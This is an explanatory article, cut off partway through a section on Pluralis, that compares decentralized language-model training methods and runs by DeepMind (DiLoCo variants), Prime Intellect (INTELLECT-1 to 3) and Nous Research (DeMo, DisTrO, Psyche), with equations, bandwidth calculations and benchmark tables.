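# Prime Intellect compared with Nous Research, Gensyn and other decentralized training efforts

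## DeepMind's DiLoCo and the problem of slow connections

Decentralized training means training one AI model on machines in separate places, connected only by slow links. Developers normally train large language models on thousands of chips in one building, connected by very fast cables. Google DeepMind, Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Pluralis, Gensyn and Covenant AI have all tried to make training less dependent on this setup, and they draw on the same academic research.

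Decentralized training can mean two things. In the first, a single company links data centers it already owns, often because no one site can supply enough electricity. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of splitting a 10-gigawatt training run into ten one-gigawatt blocks. In the second, many parties pool their machines over the ordinary internet, hoping to train a model none of them could train alone. DeepMind's work is of the first kind, and most of the other groups pursue the second. Slow connections are a problem for both, but the second kind also has to deal with machines that come and go and owners whom nobody has reason to trust.

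### Why ordinary training needs fast links

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Each training step runs a batch of text through the model, computes the direction in which each weight should move to reduce the error (the gradient), and moves the weights a little in that direction. In data parallelism, every node (a participating machine or cluster) holds the whole model and processes its own share of the batch. At every step, the nodes average their gradients and apply the same update, so their copies stay identical. If they skipped the exchange, each node would then compute gradients for a slightly different model.

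Gradients are slow to send over home internet connections because each one has as many entries as the model has weights. Epoch AI calculated the time needed for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. One exchange at 32 bits per number would take about eight days, and training needs about 235,000 exchanges, for a total of roughly 5,000 years.

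Engineers can reduce the amount of data nodes send through quantization, which uses fewer bits for each number, or sparsification, which sends only the most important numbers of an update. Model parallelism splits the model so that each node holds only a part and passes intermediate results to the next, which helps when a node's memory is too small for the whole model. DeepMind's line of work starts from the simpler idea of having nodes communicate less often.

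### DiLoCo: many steps alone, one step together

The idea descends from local SGD. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the basic training procedure described above. In local SGD, each worker runs it independently and only occasionally averages its weights with the others. Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, proved that on convex problems (those with a single valley to descend into) this method converges at the same rate as ordinary training, counted in gradients computed, while reducing the number of exchanges by a factor of up to the square root of the number of steps. Training a language model is not a convex problem, so the proof was encouraging but did not guarantee that the method would work there.

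Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted the scheme to language models. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication. One round goes like this:

1. Each of $k$ nodes starts from the same shared weights, $\theta^{(t-1)}$.
2. Each node trains alone for $H$ inner steps on its own portion of the data, using AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models. It ends with its own weights, $\theta_i^{(t)}$.
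3. Each node subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The difference is the pseudo-gradient, and the nodes average their pseudo-gradients.
4. An outer optimizer treats that average as though it were a gradient and updates the shared weights, which every node then copies.

In symbols:

$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_i^{(t)}\right), \qquad \theta^{(t)} = \text{OuterOpt}\left(\theta^{(t-1)}, \Delta^{(t)}\right)$$

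DiLoCo's outer optimizer uses Nesterov momentum. It keeps a decaying sum of pseudo-gradients, $v^{(t)} = \mu v^{(t-1)} + \Delta^{(t)}$, and moves the weights by $-\eta\,(\Delta^{(t)} + \mu v^{(t)})$, where $\eta$ is the outer learning rate and $\mu$ sets how slowly the contribution of past pseudo-gradients decays. Updates therefore grow larger in directions that the nodes agree on round after round. Subtracting only $\Delta^{(t)}$ would give the plain average of the nodes' weights, as in local SGD. Douillard and colleagues chose Nesterov momentum because it worked best in the outer step, where plain averaging and Adam both did poorly.

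The main DiLoCo experiment trained a tiny model, with 150 million parameters, on eight nodes, using 500 inner steps per round. Performance was measured by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. DiLoCo reached 15.02, against 15.30 for data-parallel training with the same amount of compute, while communicating 500 times less. Communicating even less often did surprisingly little harm, as perplexity was only 2.9% worse at 1,000 inner steps than at 50. Prime Intellect later used the method for a model of 10 billion parameters.

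DiLoCo cuts total traffic, but when the nodes synchronize, they still send the entire model in one burst and wait for it to arrive. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) avoided this burst by splitting the model into fragments of three layers and sending them in turn. With 100 inner steps and two fragments, for example, the nodes send the first fragment at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250. Training continues while a fragment is in transit, and each node blends the merged version into its weights a few steps later. The nodes also send their pseudo-gradients at 4 bits per number but sum them at 32 bits.

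On a model of 1 billion parameters and 250 billion tokens (a token is a word or piece of one), the streaming version exchanged 11 terabytes, 400 times less than the 4,418 terabytes exchanged with data parallelism, and both reached the same loss of 2.45. Peak traffic was one-eighth of what it would be if the whole model were sent at once. In simulations of models from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, nodes could spend 95% of their time computing on links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, while data parallelism needed links of 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The required speed barely rises with model size because the computing in each step grows faster than the amount of data sent, which leaves more time to send the data while the nodes compute. However, these results come from just two nodes.

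Sending the model in fragments may help keep training stable as well as smooth the traffic. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports an attempt to keep the overlap but send the whole model at once, with the merged weights arriving five steps late. Training collapsed after about 900 steps, or about 500 with the streaming paper's own settings. When only a small part of the model is out of date at any moment, the rest apparently keeps that part stable.

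### What each extra node costs

The nodes drift apart while they train alone, so one would expect averaging more of them to give a worse model. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters on one, two, four and eight nodes, with 30 inner steps per round and 20 tokens per parameter. They tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each method, then used the fitted trends to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. The table gives the loss relative to data-parallel training; a minus sign means that DiLoCo's loss was lower.

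| Model size | 1 node | 2 nodes | 4 nodes | 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |

On a single node, DiLoCo saves no communication but still slightly outperforms ordinary training, thanks to its occasional momentum step. With more nodes the loss rises, though this penalty shrinks as models grow, a trend Charles and colleagues stress. For four nodes, however, the shrinking seems to stop at 2.4 billion parameters. The losses they list put the penalty at 0.26% there, 0.27% at 4 billion (where the paper prints 0.18%) and 0.29% at 10 billion. The two larger models ran on predicted settings, not tuned ones, so these results are only weak evidence of a floor, but they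 give no evidence of further improvement.

The eight-node column also helps explain DiLoCo's 2023 win over data-parallel training, which had to use a batch eight times the usual size. Charles and colleagues found that data-parallel training deteriorates quickly when the batch gets too large, while DiLoCo is barely affected, so some of DiLoCo's advantage in 2023 probably came from the batch size. When each method used its best batch size, DiLoCo on eight nodes performed worse than data-parallel training at every scale tested.

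Epoch AI reads the paper as showing that going from one node to eight is equivalent to losing a factor of 1.5 in training compute. This roughly checks out. The paper's combined fit for a model of $N$ parameters on $M$ nodes is

$$L \approx 19.226\, N^{-0.0985} M^{0.0116}$$

Going from one node to eight multiplies the loss by $8^{0.0116}$, or about 1.024. To offset that increase, the model has to be about 1.28 times larger. Since the amount of data grows in proportion to the model's size, compute grows with the square of that size, or about 1.6-fold.

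The penalty shrinks as models grow, though. Applying the same exponent to the measured losses gives a penalty of about 2.2-fold at 35 million parameters and only 1.3-fold at 2.4 billion. Compared with ordinary data parallelism, which is the comparison a developer would care about, the penalty at 2.4 billion is nearer 1.2-fold. Charles and colleagues found that a formula in which the number of nodes changes the slope of the curve predicted new losses better than one with a constant penalty. So 1.5 is a fair summary for small models and probably too pessimistic for large ones on eight nodes. The data stop at eight nodes, so any figure for a hundred or ten thousand is a guess.

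In *MuLoCo*, Thérien, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the penalty itself, which their slides for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 list as "DiLoCo's biggest problem". Their only change is to have each node use an optimizer named Muon instead of AdamW for its inner steps. AdamW scales each weight's update separately, while Muon approximately orthogonalizes the update to a whole matrix of weights so that a few strong directions do not dominate. This makes updates from different nodes more similar in shape, so averaging them does less damage. *MuLoCo* reports lower loss than DiLoCo at every model size tried, a larger advantage with many nodes, and results competitive with data parallelism at 15 billion parameters. It is less clear whether the same treatment helps in the outer step. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) tried a rough equivalent of Muon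 there and got a loss 3.4% higher than with IsoLoCo, a variant that orthogonalizes the pseudo-gradients before applying Nesterov momentum.

### Decoupled DiLoCo: training that survives broken chips

In all these versions, the nodes still have to synchronize, so when one stalls, the others wait, however fast their connections are. Failures are constant in a very large cluster. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds.

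*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, April 2026) introduced a system that removes the need for groups of chips to wait for one another. Each group, or learner, has its own copy of the model and its own data. After every step, it reports its progress to a central synchronizer, the "syncer", which runs on ordinary processors and holds the shared weights. The model is divided into 24 fragments, and at each step the syncer merges one of them, applies the Nesterov update and sends the result back. The learner then overwrites its own version of that fragment and continues training.

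Three rules decide whose work counts in a merge:

- **The minimum quorum.** The syncer needs reports from only $K$ of the $M$ learners before it goes ahead. In most of the experiments $K$ was one. A learner that is down simply misses that merge.
- **The grace window.** With a quorum of one, the syncer would keep merging the work of whichever learner happened to finish first. So it waits a little longer for others, but only within time that would otherwise go unused. An update may take two training steps to come back; the slack is whatever remains of those two steps after gathering the quorum and synchronizing the fragment, and the window uses part of it.
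- **The weighting by tokens.** Each learner's contribution counts in proportion to the tokens it has processed since the last merge, multiplied by its tokens per step. Say one learner has processed 10 million tokens in 10 steps, and another, with half its chips down, 5 million in 10 steps. Their weights are 10 and 2.5.

The grace window proved essential. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on eight learners using two generations of Google's chips, with deliberately uneven speeds. When the syncer waited for all eight, the cluster did useful work 84% of the time and the model averaged 37.6 on a set of vision tests. A quorum of one with no grace window raised useful work to 100% but lowered the vision score to 25.7. Adding the window kept useful work at 100% and raised the score to 37.0.

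The syncer also merges pseudo-gradients differently from the original DiLoCo. Pseudo-gradients from different learners are nearly orthogonal, so a plain average of $M$ of them is shorter than each one by a factor of about $\sqrt{M}$. For most of the model, the team averages lengths and directions separately, which keeps the step size stable as learners join. This helped a great deal with 16 learners.

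The main result is higher goodput, the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training steps. At 1.2 million chips with one failure per chip per year, eight learners reached 88%. An elastic data-parallel system, which drops the failed chips and continues on the rest after a pause to reconfigure, reached 58%, and a system without elasticity reached 27%. DeepMind's public announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), charts the 88% against the 27% and omits the elastic baseline, which is the fairer comparison. The advantage also depends heavily on scale. At 150,000 chips, goodput was 98% against 88%.

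The Decoupled DiLoCo Team simulated the failures of a 1.2-million-chip cluster, at a rate they describe as aggressive, and did the physical training on roughly a thousand chips. They shrank the real batches to match what the larger cluster would have lost. The experiments therefore test how the failures affect the model, but the goodput figures depend on the simulator's assumptions about how often chips fail and how fast they recover.

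Model quality fell only slightly. A version of Google's Gemma with 5 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens under the heaviest failures, averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on vision tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for data-parallel training with no failures. In shorter runs without failures, the text scores were close at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, while vision trailed by 0.6, 2.1 and 0.9 points. The team calls this a match, which slightly overstates the vision results. Longer training seems to help, since after 1.3 trillion tokens the 2-billion-parameter model was ahead of data parallelism on both text and vision. Going from eight to sixteen learners in a short run without failures still lowered the vision average from 37.6 to 33.6.

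Decoupled DiLoCo keeps the bandwidth savings of the earlier versions. In the team's simulation of the 5-billion-parameter model spread over eight data centers, with one-second steps and chips busy 95% of the time, data parallelism needed 198 gigabits per second. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3, or 0.84 when it sent pseudo-gradients at 4 bits. Four bits looks close to the lowest usable precision, since in a test on the 2-billion-parameter model it raised the loss by 0.09%, while 2 bits raised it by 32%.

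The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model over real long-distance connections, using eight learners spread across four regions of the United States. Douillard gives the speed of the links as 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The system ran about as fast as it did in one place, while data parallelism over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team concede that the comparison is somewhat contrived, since anyone planning a large data-parallel run between regions would reserve more bandwidth first. The ability to use idle chips may be the more practical benefit. In one test, the number of learners rose from four to sixteen for part of the run, and training finished in 62% of the usual time, compared with 80% for data-parallel training with the same extra chips.

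All of this happened inside one company. The links are slow by data-center standards, but 2 gigabits per second is over thirty times the speed of the home connection in Epoch AI's example. The syncer also sets the weights using each learner's reported token count, without checking it. That is harmless among Google's own machines, but in a network open to anyone, a participant could claim more tokens than it had processed and gain more influence over the model.

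## Prime Intellect's runs, from three continents to one cluster

Prime Intellect set out to train models on machines with many different owners. Its cofounders, Johannes Hagemann and Vincent Weisser, raised a $5.5 million seed round in April 2024. Rowe (2024) reported in *Fortune* that they planned a platform to gather surplus computing power from around the world so that researchers could build open-source models together.

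Prime Intellect started by reproducing DeepMind's work. In *OpenDiLoCo*, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) repeated the main DiLoCo experiment and published the code. With eight nodes and 500 inner steps, their 150-million-parameter model reached a perplexity of 13.73, against 13.68 for data-parallel training with the same compute. DeepMind's version had beaten data parallelism, but this one caught up only at the end of 88,000 steps. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest that this is because DeepMind began with a partly trained model, while they began from scratch. The eight-node run was still well behind after 44,000 steps, so they considered four nodes better for shorter runs.

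OpenDiLoCo also tested a model of 1.1 billion parameters on four nodes, where long gaps between exchanges did more damage. Perplexity was 2% worse than with data parallelism when the nodes took 125 inner steps between exchanges, and 6% worse at 500. In a live test, the four nodes were in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware, with links of 127 to 935 megabits per second. They computed for about 67 minutes at a time and then spent five minutes exchanging updates, which was 6.9% of the total time.

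### INTELLECT-1: 10 billion parameters over the internet

Prime Intellect scaled this up almost tenfold in INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens between October 10 and November 22, 2024. Thirty companies and individuals contributed machines in five countries on three continents. The run began with four nodes and grew to 14, with a total of 112 Nvidia H100 GPUs. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the run and its software, PRIME. Inside each node, PRIME splits the model across eight GPUs joined by fast cables. Between nodes, it uses DiLoCo with 100 inner steps, which the team considered conservative.

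Exchanging updates every 100 steps cuts traffic 100-fold, and sending each number in 8 bits instead of 32 cuts it another fourfold, which gives the 400-fold reduction that Jaghouar and colleagues report. They also cite a 2,000-fold reduction, but that would require 500 steps between exchanges. PRIME still adds the numbers in 32 bits, so rounding errors do not build up during the sum.

At 8 bits per number, an update to 10 billion weights takes up 10 gigabytes. The nodes exchange updates in a ring, each passing pieces to the next. One trip around the ring adds the pieces up and another delivers the totals, so each node sends almost twice the size of the update. On a link of 500 megabits per second, the slowest the team planned for, that takes

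$$\frac{2 \times 10\ \text{GB} \times 8\ \text{bits per byte}}{0.5\ \text{Gb/s}} = 320\ \text{seconds},$$

or a little over five minutes, after 38 minutes of computing. Ordinary data parallelism at 32 bits would need about 21 minutes on the same link after every single step, and a step took only 23 seconds to compute.

The measured times were of this order:

| Location of nodes | Median time per exchange | Share of time spent computing |
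|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 s | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 s | 85.6% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 s | 83.0% |

The worldwide figure implies an effective speed of only about 340 megabits per second. A ring is as slow as its slowest link, and the team found that fast links could become slow for no apparent reason. PRIME therefore kept measuring the connections and reordering the nodes to make the slowest link as fast as possible. The private network that joined the nodes was also a bottleneck between continents. In another passage, Jaghouar and colleagues put communication at 2 to 10% of training time, which fits only the nodes in the United States. The percentages in the table also leave out the 30 to 60 minutes that training stopped every few days while a new node downloaded the current model from another node, though including these interruptions would lower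 the figures only slightly.

PRIME worked well when nodes joined or left one at a time. Each node sent a signal every two seconds, and if the signal stopped for six seconds, the others continued without that node. PRIME could not handle losing four of twelve nodes at once, and the team went back to a saved copy of the model. PRIME had less protection against dishonest contributors, since Jaghouar and colleagues describe no check on whether a node had computed its update correctly.

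It is hard to tell how much the slow links reduced the model's quality. Jaghouar and colleagues call the performance comparable to that of data-parallel training, but they did not train a second 10-billion-parameter model that way. They compare INTELLECT-1 with other developers' models instead. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5. Meta's 2023 LLaMA models, also trained on 1 trillion tokens, scored 35.1 with 7 billion parameters and 46.9 with 13 billion. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, INTELLECT-1 scored below both. Each developer used different training data, so neither result isolates the effect of DiLoCo.

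Research on INTELLECT-1 was also a joint effort. Five of the report's twelve authors worked elsewhere: one at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, three at the model developer Arcee AI and one at the cloud company Together AI. Elie Bakouch of Hugging Face worked on the training data, and the Arcee team helped turn the raw model into an assistant. Max Ryabinin of Together AI advised on the research. He had earlier co-written Hivemind, the open-source library that OpenDiLoCo ran on, and PRIME's method of rounding numbers to 8 bits also came from his earlier work. In its *INTELLECT-1 Release*, Prime Intellect thanked Arthur Douillard of DeepMind and announced that it would scale the approach "to frontier model sizes", with payments to attract more machines.

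### INTELLECT-2: remote machines write the answers

The next large run applied reinforcement learning to Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, rather than extending INTELLECT-1's pre-training. When the run started in April 2025, Prime Intellect argued in *INTELLECT-2* that this kind of training gave decentralized efforts their first chance to match the best models.

In reinforcement learning, copies of the model write answers to problems, and a trainer changes the weights to make the better answers more likely. These two jobs need very different connections. The copies don't need to communicate with one another, and they send back mostly text, which is tiny compared with a pseudo-gradient. They also need less memory than a trainer, so some consumer GPUs can run them. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that writing answers took about 4.5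 times as much computation as training on them.

One step of INTELLECT-2 worked as follows:

1. A central training cluster published its latest weights, and software called SHARDCAST delivered them to the remote nodes.
2. The remote nodes wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems in mathematics and programming. A correct answer scored 1 and an incorrect one 0, with a deduction for missing a target length.
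3. Validators checked the answers using a method called TOPLOC.
4. The training cluster compared each answer with the others for the same problem, then adjusted the weights to favor those that scored above average.

If all 16 answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, comparing them provides no training signal. The system discards these groups and generates more, which shifts even more of the work to the remote nodes.

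SHARDCAST works like the networks that deliver video online. It cuts the weights into pieces and sends them through relay servers. A node can start downloading before a relay has the whole file. Sending 62 gigabytes to all the nodes took 14 minutes on average, a rate of about 590 megabits per second. If the trainer had waited for the delivery and then for the new answers, its GPUs would have spent most of their time idle.

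INTELLECT-2 avoided this wait with asynchronous reinforcement learning, in which the trainer uses answers generated with slightly old weights. In the main runs, the weights were two steps old. Jaghouar and colleagues first tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that even a four-step delay left the learning curve unchanged. This is plausible because a correct solution remains correct even if an older version of the model wrote it. DiLoCo has a harder problem because its nodes' copies of the weights diverge.

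Anyone with suitable hardware could join, so the system had to detect cheating. The obvious way to cheat is to save money by running a smaller or more heavily quantized model. TOPLOC makes each node record a compact fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens. A validator then runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the fingerprints. This is up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because the validator can process all the tokens together instead of one at a time. The fingerprints tolerate the small numerical differences between types of GPU, and recording them slowed the nodes by only about 1%.

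A dishonest node could still generate text with a small model and then run it once through the large one to get valid fingerprints. To catch this, validators check the probability the large model assigns to each token, since text from another model contains too many very unlikely tokens. Other checks stop a node from ending its answers early or picking easy problems. Validators inspect a random sample, and a node that fails is removed and penalized.

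The scores themselves had weaker protection. The remote nodes ran the programs the model wrote and reported whether they passed the tests. The only check on these reports that Jaghouar and colleagues describe is that scores must fall within set limits.

INTELLECT-2 was therefore only partly decentralized. Outsiders' computers generated the answers, while Prime Intellect controlled the training cluster, the validators and the relay servers. The software that assigned work to nodes was also centralized, and Jaghouar and colleagues list it as a possible single point of failure that they hoped to replace. They thank 18 compute contributors by name.

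The finished model was slightly better than QwQ-32B at what it had practiced:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

These gains are very small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 2.2 points is less than one extra problem. The run also aimed to let users set how long the model thinks, but the model did not learn to keep to the requested length. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left little room for improvement. They also found it less stable to train than a similar model that had not been through it. So INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that strangers' machines can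 supply usable training data on time, but weak evidence that training on that data produces a better model.

When INTELLECT-2 launched, Clark (2025) wrote in *Import AI 409* that its success would change the number of potential players in advanced AI. That may be true, but a group copying INTELLECT-2 would still need its own training cluster and a strong model to start from.

### INTELLECT-3 and the company in 2026

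Prime Intellect did all its work on INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, in one cluster. The model has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (*INTELLECT-3*, 2025) started from GLM-4.5-Air Base, a pre-trained model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and trained it further for two months on 512 Nvidia H200 GPUs in 64 nodes. The links between nodes ran at 400 gigabits per second, nearly 700 times the speed at which SHARDCAST had delivered weights. An early method of sharing gradients still congested the network, and the team had to replace it.

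INTELLECT-3 outperformed its closest comparison much more clearly than INTELLECT-2 did. That comparison is GLM-4.5-Air, Z.ai's own finished model built from the same base. INTELLECT-3 beat it on all six tests that Senghaas and colleagues report, by 88.0 to 82.0 on AIME 2025 and 69.3 to 61.5 on LiveCodeBench, but by only about one point on GPQA-Diamond. Part of the improvement came from an earlier stage of training, in which the model learned to imitate worked answers, many generated by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

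The asynchronous design carried over from INTELLECT-2. During reinforcement learning, 16 nodes trained the model and 44 generated answers. When new weights were ready, the generating nodes paused, loaded them and resumed their unfinished answers, so one answer could come from several versions of the model. The system discarded answers that involved more than eight versions. Without these mid-answer updates, each step took more than twice as long. Asynchrony evidently helps even on fast links, because some answers take far longer to generate than others.

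So almost three-quarters of the nodes were doing the job that outsiders had done for INTELLECT-2. At SHARDCAST's speed, sending 106 billion weights at 16 bits each would take about 48 minutes, or roughly two of INTELLECT-3's 25-minute steps. The method can tolerate that delay, so slow delivery alone would not have ruled out using outsiders again. But remote nodes would have needed enough memory for a model more than three times as large as INTELLECT-2. Senghaas and colleagues do not explain why they used a single cluster. Their plans for future work cover more reinforcement learning, more varied training tasks and agents that work for longer, but do not mention decentralized training.

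By then the company was selling the tools it had built for itself. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3* (2025) presents the model as built with software that customers can use to train their own. A managed training service called Lab became generally available in May 2026. The company also has a marketplace that rents out GPUs from many providers, according to the investor-data site Sacra. This is still pooled computing in a sense, but each customer rents a machine or a cluster for its own purposes.

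Prime Intellect announced a 2026 funding round led by Radical Ventures, with Nvidia's and Intel's investment arms participating, in *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*. It reported more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualized revenue. Palazzolo, in *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference*, puts its valuation in July at $1 billion and counts it among the "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out computing power for AI. In October it bought Moondream, whose founders will lead its work on running models faster (Bishop, 2026, *Prime Intellect acquires Moondream, a vision AI startup founded in Seattle*). The same month, Thomas, Müller and Karten (2026), in *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust*, described using more than 2,000 AI agents to rewrite the company's coding tool.

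The word "decentralized" does not appear in the funding announcement. In it, Prime Intellect argues that pre-training concentrated the best AI in a few laboratories, while reinforcement learning lets ordinary companies train models on their own products. A year earlier, the company had promoted reinforcement learning because it suited scattered machines. Neither the announcement nor the INTELLECT-3 report gives a reason for the change.

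Prime Intellect does not seem to have trained another model on pooled machines since INTELLECT-2. Its *Latest Updates*, a list of its posts up to June 2026, includes only one later project of a similar kind, SYNTHETIC-2, in which contributors generated four million worked answers as training data in mid-2025. Radical Ventures still describes the company as a builder of "decentralized infrastructure" and credits it with up to 96% utilization across several continents. In INTELLECT-1, utilization was 83% across three continents and reached 96% only when all the nodes were in the United States.

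## Nous Research, Pluralis and Gensyn

In INTELLECT-1, every node held the whole model and exchanged a large update every 100 steps. Nous Research has its nodes send very little data at every step. Pluralis splits the model, so people can contribute with a single gaming GPU. Gensyn concentrates on paying strangers for their work without having to trust them.

### Nous Research: a little at every step

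Nous Research develops open models, including the Hermes series. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, introduced the method behind its training network. The name stands for Decoupled Momentum Optimization. Normally the nodes average their gradients, so they all have the same momentum, or running sum of past gradients. In DeMo, each node builds up its own momentum and shares only the largest parts of it:

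1. The node computes a gradient on its own data and adds it to its momentum.
2. It cuts the momentum into blocks of 64 by 64 numbers and applies a discrete cosine transform, the operation that JPEG uses to compress images. This rewrites each block as 4,096 coefficients, each giving the strength of one wave pattern.
3. It picks the $k$ largest coefficients in each block and sends their values and positions to the other nodes.
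4. It subtracts some or all of what it sent from its own momentum. The rest stays behind and can build up until it is large enough to send.
5. It averages the coefficients from all nodes, reverses the transform and updates the weights. In the basic version, every weight moves by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the result.

For node $i$ with gradient $G^i$ and momentum $M^i$, and leaving out weight decay, this is

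$$M^i \leftarrow \beta M^i + G^i, \qquad Q^i = \text{Top-}k(\text{DCT}(M^i)), \qquad M^i \leftarrow M^i - \alpha\,\text{DCT}^{-1}(Q^i)$$

$$X \leftarrow X - \eta\,\text{sign}\!\left(\text{DCT}^{-1}(\overline{Q})\right)$$

where $X$ is the weights, $\overline{Q}$ the average over nodes and $\eta$ the learning rate. All nodes apply the same update, so their copies of the model stay almost identical, unlike DiLoCo's. The subtraction turned out to be essential. Without it, the nodes kept picking the same coefficients and sending nearly the same update.

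Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* explains the method by analogy with JPEG, which works because a few frequencies carry most of an image. The experiments don't quite support this explanation. A random rotation of each block worked slightly better than the cosine transform, which Peng and colleagues kept because it is faster. The benefit seems to come from mixing the numbers in a block before choosing among them, not from anything special about frequencies.

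They trained models of 300 million and 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using 64 H100 GPUs. The results for the larger model were:

| Method | Sent per GPU per step | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, full exchange | 2,417 MB | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| DeMo, $k=16$ | 55 MB | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| DeMo, $k=2$ | 6.9 MB | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| DeMo, $k=1$ | 3.4 MB | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

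Nous Research's DeMo optimizer matched AdamW while sending 350 times less data between GPUs. The comparison may favor DeMo, because AdamW ran with recommended learning rates that were not tuned for these runs.

DiLoCo saves about as much, since with 500 inner steps it would average 4.8 MB per step on the same model. DeMo avoids DiLoCo's large bursts, but its nodes have to communicate at every step. Each node also downloads every other node's selection, so each node's downloads grow with the number of nodes, unlike in the ring that INTELLECT-1 used.

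DisTrO is Nous's family of optimizers built on DeMo. Nodes now send only the sign of each coefficient, which makes messages more than three times smaller, and they start the next step while updates from the previous one are still arriving. *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* claims a 1,000- to 10,000-fold reduction in traffic. The DeMo results, combined with the threefold saving, support roughly the lower figure.

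Nous ran its first large public test in December 2024, training a model with 15 billion parameters. VentureBeat reported that the hardware was at several sites in the United States and Europe. It came from Oracle, Lambda Labs and other cloud providers, so the run tested training over slow links but not on home computers. Nous says the run lasted more than 11,000 steps, took in new nodes along the way and was unaffected when individual nodes failed.

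Psyche, Nous's training network, coordinates its runs through Solana, a public blockchain. A program on the blockchain keeps the list of participants, starts each phase of a run and supplies the random numbers that decide which node trains on which data. Nodes send their updates directly to each other, and some act as witnesses, reporting whose updates have arrived. Psyche therefore has no central scheduler like the one in INTELLECT-2.

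However, an update can arrive on time and still be wrong, and Nous Research calls practical verification an open problem. Two honest nodes get slightly different results from the same data, partly because GPUs add numbers in different orders. Any check has to tolerate these differences, and an attacker could use that tolerance to nudge the model in one direction over many steps. Nous screened the participants on its test network.

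Nous's most ambitious run was Consilience, a model of 40 billion parameters that it planned to train on 20 trillion tokens, 20 times as many as INTELLECT-1. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* calls it the largest distributed pre-training run ever, but doesn't say how many tokens it processed. The run probably covered only a small part of the planned 20 trillion. Psyche Foundation hosts versions of the model from mid-May to mid-August 2025. Psyche later processed 144,000 tokens per second when training a model of similar size. At that speed, three months would cover about 1.1 trillion tokens, and the full 20 trillion would take more than four years.

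Nous described the change of plan as a move from "provability to performance". It wanted a better training recipe before another large run, so it began training small models on different data mixtures and comparing them. By November 2025, Psyche Foundation's list included six such models with 4 billion parameters each. Testing small models first is normal practice in AI laboratories, but it left Psyche without a completed large pre-training run.

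The best evidence for DisTrO at scale comes from post-training. Nous trained Hermes 4.3, based on a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance, once on 24 Psyche nodes in separate data centers and once conventionally. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that the Psyche version did better on a set of tests and that communication added no time to training. This suggests that slow links did little harm, but Nous ran each version only once and changed the optimizer as well as the network, so the higher scores may have nothing to do with distributed training. Prime Intellect never made such a direct comparison for INTELLECT-1.

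*DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for DeMo. DeMo assumes that the whole model fits on one GPU, so *DeToNATION* splits the model among the GPUs within a node and uses DeMo's kind of exchange only between nodes. The validation loss was similar to that of AdamW with full synchronization, and training was much faster. The paper also tests other ways of choosing what to send and questions some of DeMo's choices.

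Nous's business, like Prime Intellect's, has moved toward other products. In October 2026, Nous raised $90 million to bring its Hermes agent to businesses, according to Dina (2026, *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses*). Hermes is an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines.

### Pluralis: splitting the model between strangers

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) argues that requiring every node to hold the whole model shuts out individuals. An open network therefore has to split the model across nodes. Pluralis does this with pipeline parallelism, in which each machine holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage. The stages process text in order, and gradients pass back through them.

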